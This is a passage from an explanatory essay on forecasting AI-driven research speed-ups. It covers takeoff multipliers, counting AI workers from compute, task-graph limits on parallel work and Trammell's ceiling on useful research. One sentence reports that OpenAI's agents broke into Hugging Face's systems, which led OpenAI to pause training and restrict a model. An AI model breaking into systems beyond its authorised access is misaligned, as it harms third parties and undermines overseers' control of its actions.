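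Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years for the next step by assuming that AI can do the work of a median researcher at the company after ten years' worth of human research, and that reaching the level of the best one takes another five. Total research therefore has to grow by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the next milestone as two more jumps of the same size, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 19. If the jump from the median researcher to the best had taken ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

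The 95-year estimate came from a similar formula with more uncertain inputs, so its interval extends to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the estimate is probably too high.

The multiplier of 5 came from thinking about how a company would use its chips if coding took almost no time. The guess was that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run, so research as a whole would speed up much less.

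Much of the gain comes from concentrating the chips on one project. Suppose a company's most important team normally gets 20% of them. Giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost at once and the team could go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that, for research as a whole, this flexibility is worth a factor of 1.5 to 3. They then list four other effects:

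- Smaller experiments, where these would do: 1.2 to 2
- Less waste, because AIs catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early: 1.2 to 2
- More elaborate experiments that test more things at once: 1.1 to 1.5
- Shared blind spots, because the AIs are copies of each other: 0.8 to 1

Multiplied together, the five ranges give 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10), which they lowered to 5. They call this "just a guess".

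Two results suggest that this way of guessing gives numbers that are too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar list for the superhuman researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought was implausible. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if each person had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their average answer was about 5, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the 417 is a reason to lower the coder's multiplier too. However, including the help that a superhuman coder would give in choosing experiments, which they had left out, would raise it.

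For the superhuman researcher, they relied on surveys instead. They started with researchers who think 30 times faster but have the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. From a poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted by judgement, they estimated that this scarcity would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it for the loss of diversity. This gave 26, and a calculation from the earlier survey gave 24, so they settled on 25.

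### How far other forecasters agreed

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. For the first step, the forecasters' combined median was 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and the upper end of their range was 2.1 years instead of 0.95. They expected a superhuman researcher in October 2027 rather than July.

For the second step, three of the forecasters estimated that people would need 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected the step to take a year with AI, over three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Dividing the median time for people by the median time with AI suggests an average multiplier of about 12 for the forecasters and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. They therefore disagreed mainly about how much AI would help, not about how hard the research was, which a reader could not tell from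 the two calendar times alone.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They believe forecasting takeoff requires such judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Their surveys do little to reduce this reliance on judgement, since they asked only a handful of people about situations that nobody has experienced.

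### The model that replaced the division

The same month, the AI Futures Project published a new model that removes the need to guess each human-only time separately. As Lifland explained to AXRP, it calculates how much research effort each improvement needs and how much the improved AI can supply. Effort depends on how many experiments the company can run and on its "research taste", meaning how well it chooses and interprets them. The model also accounts for growth in computing power, which the takeoff forecast left out.

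Two quantities largely determine whether progress speeds up. One is how much cumulative research must grow to make software ten times more efficient. The other is how much a tenfold gain in efficiency improves the AI's research taste, and so increases research effort.

Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency requires ten times as much total research as the one before. If it also makes the AI's research 20 times more productive, the next gain takes half as long, and progress accelerates. If it makes the research only five times more productive, the next gain takes twice as long. (This ignores improvement partway through each gain.)

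The group estimates the first quantity from the history of AI since the early or mid 2010s. For the second, it uses surveys about how much better the best researchers are than the median ones, and data on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland says the uncertainty is still large. But people who disagree can now argue about measurable quantities instead of whether a step would take people 95 years.

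The new model generally predicts a slower takeoff. In the 2026 interview, Lifland's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, and he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. His median is longer than the original one-year forecast partly because he starts from a less capable AI, an "automated coder" good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

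In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* slowed the forecast takeoff further by adding the time needed to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, who made the forecasts with Lifland and Kokotajlo, suspects that real research has other unavoidable delays that the model leaves out. He therefore gives a 25% chance that such delays keep the time from an automated coder to AI as good as top experts at six months or more.

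In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the starting date later, but it has since moved them earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder changed from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months.

### One multiplier for very different kinds of work

The main weakness of the division method is that it applies one multiplier to work that AI speeds up very unevenly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the progress of the last century compressed into a decade, which amounts to a multiplier of ten for everything. They also discuss "asymmetric acceleration", in which some things speed up more than others.

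The speed-up is very uneven even within AI research, where Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to become 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* predicts that less capable AIs, which can complete eight-hour tasks somewhat reliably, will transform engineering, but gives only a 15% chance that they would make overall AI progress more than twice as fast.

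A single multiplier also doesn't account for the possibility that AI helps least with the slowest work. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step, people would need two years if the problem is building training environments and five if it is a scientific obstacle. At a constant multiplier of 5, these become about five months and one year. But building environments is mostly coding, which is what a superhuman coder does best, while overcoming a scientific obstacle requires ideas. If the coder made building environments ten times faster and overcoming the obstacle only twice as fast, the times would be about two and a half months and two and a half years. The chance of a long delay would then be much greater than the forecast implies.

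A multiplier estimated for one technology is even less reliable when applied to another. In the earlier example of a tool for atomically precise manufacturing, making only the design work instantaneous shortened the project from 120 weeks to 100, a multiplier of 1.2. Dividing the 120 weeks by the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 would give 24 weeks.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the takeoff forecast on these grounds. Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that don't speed up limit the overall speed-up. A commenter replies that uneven performance across tasks matters for the superhuman coder but not for a superhuman researcher, which by definition does every research task better than the best people. That answers the objection about skills, but a superhuman researcher would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

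Kokotajlo and Lifland's stronger reply is that AI can change what the work consists of. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make it any faster. If the researchers still had to run the same number of experiments, research could at most double in speed. But if AI chooses much better experiments, each one teaches the researchers more and they need fewer of them, so research could speed up by more than a factor of two.

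This argument is good where AI can replace many mediocre experiments with a few good ones. It could also apply to the tool example if better designs meant fewer rounds of testing. But it doesn't help with steps that the project must include however clever the researchers are. If a nanofactory only counts as working once it has run for a month while inspectors watch, the last step takes a month whatever the multiplier.

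## Specifying the AI workers: ability, number and speed

Estimating a separate speed-up for each task, instead of one multiplier for the whole project, requires assumptions about what the AI workers can do, how many the project has and how fast they work. These assumptions affect each other because the same chips can run many AI workers or fewer, faster ones, and a more capable AI usually needs more computing power per worker.

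### Three levels of ability

The least demanding of the usual assumptions is that AI could replace any remote worker, meaning anyone who does their whole job through a computer. This doesn't specify the worker's skill. Some remote workers answer customers' emails and others are theoretical chemists, and a nanotechnology project mostly needs the chemists. It also doesn't account for hands-on experience. A chemist who analyses data at home may understand it only because she has spent years at the microscope. The estimator should therefore name the jobs that the AI can do.

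Researchers can test this level directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI's work on freelance projects, such as animation or architecture, with a paid professional's. These projects come with instructions, but employees often have to work out what the job requires. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone to find and fix the rest, so this score doesn't mean the models could replace 65% of the staff.

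A more demanding assumption is that each AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's essay assumes this level for its billion AIs, and the AI Futures Project calls it "top-human-expert-dominating AI". One such AI would be more capable than any single person, because it would at least match both the best surface chemist and the best programmer. But there are no experts at building nanofactories, so matching the best person might not be enough. The word "virtually" also allows exceptions, and the project could be held up if a task on the critical path is one of them.

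The third level is an AI far better than any person, usually called superintelligence. The term leaves open how much better the AI is, and at what. It could mean an AI that designs a molecular tool in a minute, or one that predicts chemical reactions so well that the laboratory needs one round of testing instead of 20. As in the earlier example of a molecular tool, the second AI would save far more time. An estimator who assumes superintelligence should say which tasks it shortens and which experiments it makes unnecessary.

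### Estimating for AI that nobody can model

Some people object that nobody can do this for a superintelligence. Its abilities might be uneven in ways that are hard to predict, and it might act in ways people couldn't think of, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho partly agree. As described earlier, they respond by making the estimate for expert-level AIs, because if those could develop a technology in a given time, better ones could too. They point out that economists already reason this way, since the argument that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year often assumes only that AI matches human abilities.

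The reply gives an upper limit on the time. Suppose an analyst shows that a million expert-level AIs would build a nanofactory in six years. A million better AIs could follow the same plan, so they would need at most six years. The analysis provides no lower limit, so they might need five years or six months.

Cotra forecasts that AIs will develop such technologies in a year or two. Her AIs are superhuman, so a six-year estimate for expert-level AIs wouldn't refute her forecast. A critic would have to identify a delay that greater intelligence can't remove, such as the eight years a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take to reach the nearest star. Such delays are hard to establish for most technologies because nobody knows the minimum number of experiments needed.

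Even the upper limit of six years holds only under three conditions. First, the smarter AI has to be at least as good as the expert-level AI at every task in the plan. A system that outperforms all mathematicians but is worse than a good postdoc at working out why an experiment failed might take longer than six years. Second, the smarter AIs must be at least as numerous and as fast, and have the same machines. If each needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips would run 10,000 of them instead of a million. Third, the original estimate has to be right. If the analyst overlooked a step like imaging diamond, six years might be too short for both the expert-level AIs and the smarter ones.

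### Counting workers from computing power

AI models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The estimator can use them to convert computing power into a number of workers:

number of workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed to do one person's daily work

Epoch AI used this formula to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could have run around September 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

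Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from how much people used the model. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens a day, and other companies' software that uses the model adds a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion.

The number of tokens needed to do a person's daily work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On the software tasks that METR uses to test AI, GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

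| Tokens for one person's daily work | Where the figure comes from | Workers, from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 800,000 | METR's tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 2.7 million | Implied by Epoch AI's median | 7 million |
| 8 million | METR's tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, instead gives only about 100,000 workers.

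The right number of tokens depends on the work. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, whereas an AI looking for a new chemical reaction might use millions on ideas that fail. An estimator should use a figure from tasks similar to the project's, but none of these figures comes from laboratory science.

The figure of 7 million counts eight-hour working days. Because the chips run for 24 hours, it corresponds to about 2.3 million people working at any one time. Denain and Ho's example of one worker per H100 would give 480,000 workers on the same chips. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do, which would give 960,000.

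The calculation also counts all the tokens that OpenAI was producing for its customers. If a nanotechnology project got 1% of those tokens, it would have 70,000 workers rather than 7 million.

The supply of chips is growing quickly. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers) future hardware could run. They started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips companies can make. They found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

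These numbers count running copies rather than human-worker equivalents, so an estimator still has to decide how much work each copy does. The larger number is also for less capable AI, so combining 2 billion workers with the abilities of the best model would require far more computing power than the hardware provides.

### Three kinds of speed

The speed of an AI worker can mean how fast it generates text, how soon it finishes a task or how many hours a week it works. Generation speed is the easiest to measure but the least useful. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours thinks about 8 a second, so an AI that generates 80 a second is ten times as fast. But if the AI needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and generates them one after another, it takes between 21 minutes and three and a half hours, so it could be almost three times as fast as a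 person at one task and take three and a half times as long at another.

The time needed to finish a task also includes waiting for programs to run and pages to load. OpenAI reports that in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Tasks on another test, Mind2Web, took about half as long after OpenAI improved both the model and the software through which it uses a computer. These self-reported figures compare one AI with another, so they don't give a speed factor relative to people.

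An AI can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person who works 40 hours. Even if it took as long as a person on each task, it would do a person's month of work in about a week. This gain disappears when the AI has to wait for people who are off work, or for a microscope that a laboratory already runs day and night.

The two gains multiply, so an AI that finishes tasks in half the time and works around the clock all week, a factor of 4.2, gets through them 8.4 times as fast. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 7 million by 4.2 would count the nights twice, because the daily token count already includes them. The only adjustment needed is for weekends, a factor of 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4.

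### Many slow workers or fewer fast ones

A given set of chips can run fewer AI workers if each one works faster. If the total number of tokens stayed the same, hardware that could run a million workers at human speed could instead run 10,000 at a hundred times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coders number 30 per researcher and each work 30 times as fast as a person, so they take as much computing power as 900 copies per researcher at human speed.

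In practice, making each worker faster also reduces the total number of tokens the workers generate per second. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, from memory. One read can serve a whole batch of copies, each generating its own next token. A smaller batch makes each copy faster but leaves more of the chips' capacity idle. Suppose a group of chips can run 200 copies at 50 tokens a second or 20 copies at 150. Tripling each copy's speed then cuts the total from 10,000 tokens a second to 3,000.

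Long tasks make this worse because each copy has its own record of what it has read and done, which the chips also have to read from memory. Epoch AI notes that its worker count leaves out how fast the models run, and that a better calculation could include memory speed.

The task graph determines which choice is better. Many slow copies would do well on a project that has to simulate 10,000 separate molecules, while one fast copy would sooner finish a long derivation in which each step depends on the last. A project could run fast copies on the critical path and cheaper, slower ones on everything else. It could also pause a copy that is waiting for an experiment and use the chips for another, which an employer can't do with a person.

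### How good AI was at research in 2026

By 2026, AI was able to do much of the engineering in AI research. On some well-defined problems it chose experiments better than human experts, but it still did badly on open-ended questions. Nearly all the evidence comes from software and AI research, so it is a weak guide to AI's ability in chemistry or spacecraft development.

One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) re-estimated it for 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the new estimates were generally within the earlier margins of error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That is close to the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure, so the result doesn't show whether the model could also do work that takes people weeks.

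A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not how fast it works. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who completed it and gives the AI no time limit, according to the blog emptysqua.re. An AI with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in one hour or in 30. It also fails half of such tasks. If a route contained ten of them in a row and nobody caught the failures, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 0.1%.

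In September 2026 OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

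The need for human help could limit the number of AI workers. Suppose 1,000 AI workers do six-hour tasks at human speed, day and night, and half of the tasks each need 15 minutes of a person's time. They would do 4,000 tasks a day and need 500 hours of help, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. If the AI workers were ten times as fast, they would need about 625 people. A modeller who assumes a million fast workers must therefore also assume either that they need almost no help or that the project has hundreds of thousands of supervisors.

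OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic has reported the same kind of figures about itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), "leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5. The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much sooner projects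 finish.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of open-ended research, run by researchers outside the AI companies. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to detect a change in the data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

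The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

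This weakness would matter a great deal in a project like the Nanofactory Collaboration's, where Moriarty's team had to switch from diamond to silicon. The agents rarely made that kind of change after the first ten hours. Still, Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

AI did much better when the problem had a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results. They gave models and human experts eight problems in AI research, each with up to 40 hours on one H100. Another AI wrote all the code so coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt became the standard.

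Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run of the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If the same advantage held for molecular tools, which nobody has shown, a team that would otherwise need 20 equally long rounds of testing might need only nine.

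The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.8, which failed in Kirgis and colleagues' test, scored 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's, slightly below the best expert. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems also came with a quick and reliable measure of success, which open-ended research usually lacks. When they withheld this measure on four problems, the score of an intermediate model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

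They also found no truly new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not have needed any. If the models cannot produce new ideas, that could be a serious problem for a technology that requires an invention.

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it seemed to become 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, although the interval for this estimate (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, meaning no gain. It also cost 53% more to run, so a project using this option on a fixed budget could afford about a third fewer runs.

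### Whether the AI improves during the project

The estimator also has to decide whether to assume that the AI stays the same until the project ends. Under that assumption, the estimate is how long this particular AI would take, which people can check even if they disagree about future AI progress. As a forecast, the estimate is probably too long, because a project that lasts several years would normally switch to better models as they appeared.

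This choice can make a large difference to a long project, but would hardly matter for one lasting a few months. Adding up the periods as before shows that a project that would take six years with a fixed AI would take only 2.75 years if every part of it doubled in speed at the start of each new year.

The rate of improvement is hard to choose, even with good data, because it depends on what is measured. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best models' efficiency with chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Over a year, these trends give factors of 16 and 1.8, from the same models on the same problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation,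 not a forecast.

Better models may also reach a project late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then restricted its researchers' use of the model Astra because it might be capable of cyberattacks. The computing power OpenAI allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week.

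The number of workers can grow even if the AI doesn't improve, because companies keep adding chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's spending on computing power roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025. An estimator could therefore hold the AI's abilities constant and let the workforce double every year, then make a second estimate in which the AI improves as well. If AI workers do the research that improves the AI, the estimator has to subtract them from the project's workforce, since a chip can't run an AI researcher and a nanotechnologist at the same time.

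## How far the work can be divided among more workers

A million AI workers wouldn't finish a project a million times faster than one would, because many would have to wait for earlier tasks to be finished, some would duplicate each other's work, and all would spend time coordinating. Computer scientists have an exact result for the waiting. Duplication and coordination are harder to calculate, and economists usually represent all three effects with one rough number.

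### What the task graph allows

The exact result comes from splitting a computer program among many processors. For a project, let W be the total work in worker-years (a worker-year is what one worker does in a year at human speed), C the length of the critical path in years, and p the number of workers. The project time T then lies between two limits:

max(W/p, C) ≤ T ≤ W/p + C

Lecture notes from San José State University call the two parts of the lower limit the work law and the span law. A thousand workers can't do more than a thousand worker-years of work in a year, and no number of workers can finish the critical path in less than C. The upper limit holds if no worker is idle while a task is ready to start.

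MIT (2024) gives a short proof of the upper limit. On days when at least p tasks are ready, all p workers are busy. There can be at most W/p such days, where W is now in worker-days, because by then all the work would be done. On every other day fewer than p tasks are ready, so the workers do all of them and the longest remaining chain gets a day shorter. There can be at most C such days, so the project takes at most W/p + C days.

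Suppose a project has 10,000 worker-years of work and a critical path of five years.

| Workers | Speed | W/p | C | Project time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Human | 5 years | 5 years | 5 to 10 years |
| 10,000 | Human | 1 year | 5 years | 5 to 6 years |
| 1,000,000 | Human | 4 days | 5 years | 5 years, plus at most 4 days |
| 10,000 | 50 times human | 1 week | 5 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |

Increasing the workforce from 10,000 to a million saves at most a year, because nearly all the extra workers spend the project waiting. According to lecture notes from NYU, the greatest possible speed-up over a single worker is W/C, which here is 2,000 regardless of the size of the workforce.

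Making the workers 50 times faster shortens both terms, provided all the work is thinking. If one of the five years were spent waiting for experiments, the project would still take more than a year. For a project like this one, an estimator who can choose between more workers and faster workers on the same chips should therefore usually choose faster workers. At best, chips that run a million workers at human speed could run 20,000 at 50 times human speed. Even if the inefficiency of small batches cut that number to 1,000, the project would take 10 to 16 weeks instead of five years.

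These limits assume an unusually well-run project, in which any worker can do any task, handing out tasks takes no time, and the graph is drawn correctly. Princeton University's *Parallel schedules* points out that handing out tasks always takes some time, even when the workers are processors.

An estimate can easily make the critical path too long by copying the order in which a small team would work. A team with one furnace might take ten months to test ten materials one after another, while ten teams with one furnace each could test them all in a month. The ten months belong on the critical path only if each result determines which material to try next.

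### Duplication and coordination

Doubling a factory's workers, machines and materials can at least double its output of the same product, but doubling the inputs to research may not double the useful results. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, points out that two teams with the same idea have produced little more than one team would have, since a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only to the extent that research can be divided into different useful tasks and the results combined.

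AI systems doing research already duplicate each other's work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI-run laboratories worked in parallel and wrote 40 papers each. They reached given levels of performance sooner than a single laboratory did, but they duplicated some work, and the cost rose from $92 to about $280. A project with plenty of chips might pay three times as much to finish sooner, but redundant work would be a bigger problem if it used up time on a scarce microscope.

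Coordination can cause even greater losses. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, for the claim that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. This is because each pair of workers may need to communicate, and ten workers form 45 pairs while a thousand form about 500,000. Suppose each worker spends one minute a day with every colleague. In a team of 100, that takes up about a fifth of an eight-hour day. A team of 240 spends half its time talking and does as much as 120 people working alone. Adding a 241st member doesn't increase output, and in a team of 481, talking takes up the whole day.

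Large organisations avoid this by grouping people into teams that mostly talk through their managers, which takes less time but loses information. AI workers might do much better. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the survey of AI company researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. One researcher expected large gains if AI workers removed the communication problems of human companies, but suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies run despite those problems.

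Copies of an AI are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but this also makes them likely to duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says AI teams are much less varied today.

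### Raising the number of researchers to a power

Economists usually put waiting, duplication and coordination into one exponent. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation of this kind:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β accounts for research getting harder as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.32 if λ is 0.4.

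| Increase in researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 times | 100 | 25 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 250 | 63 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on a number that nobody knows well. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume about 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. In a reply to a commenter, Greenblatt used 0.4, which he called about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed this figure came from studies of software engineering. All three values are rough judgements about software and AI research, so they are weak evidence about chemistry.

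How far research can be divided among more workers is hard to judge from history, because problems have become harder as the number of researchers has grown. If ten times as many people make progress only twice as fast as their predecessors, the reason may be that they get in each other's way or that their problems are harder.

The exponent λ probably also falls as the workforce grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers could split up the easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide. A λ that fits a doubling of staff would then be much too high for a thousandfold increase.

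### Trammell's ceiling on useful research

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines engineers at a robot factory trying to make robots more cheaply. He argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

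He therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model. Useful research effort equals the effort available, up to the amount that people currently know how to use at once. He calls the means of raising this ceiling "parallelization technology". His examples are software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and a simulator of the factory accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at the same time.

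Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and could use at most 100,000. AI then multiplies the number of researchers by ten every year, while better tools double that maximum.

| Year | Researchers available | Most the field can use | Researchers who help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
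| 4 | 10,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 |

The ceiling makes no difference in the first two years, so a model fitted only to those years would leave it out. From the third year on, useful effort only doubles each year, however many researchers AI adds. Trammell thinks history resembles the early years of this table, because a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them.

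His main concern is the loop in which AI improves AI, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the usual argument, the loop should accelerate if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation with all software research automated and 5% automation in other sectors, in which growth became infinite within six years.

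With Trammell's ceiling, the result also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

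Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling on how much parallel work can speed up AI research. First, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. A company couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because storing all the versions of a ten-trillion-parameter model would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Second, researchers have to coordinate, since a million of them need a million plans that don't repeat each other.

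He doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion, and he has no estimate of its height. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by making each one better at choosing experiments. He suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Every group would start from the same point, so the greater difficulty of later problems would not distort the comparison as it does in historical data.

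Economists haven't generally adopted the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still raises the amount of research labour to a constant power. In a bottom-up estimate, the ceiling is roughly the number of workers who can do useful work on the task graph at the same time. A new simulator raises it by allowing tasks that were done in sequence to be done in parallel. If the project has to build that simulator first, the task graph should also include the work of building it.

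### The slow corporations argument

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay on slow corporations with Lifland's help, tried to estimate the effect of automating AI research by asking about the reverse, an AI company that loses most of its staff and nearly all of its time. This may be easier to imagine than 200,000 superb researchers working at 50 times human speed, which most people find hard to picture.

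| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median at a leading AI company | A normal mixture | All like the world's 100 best |
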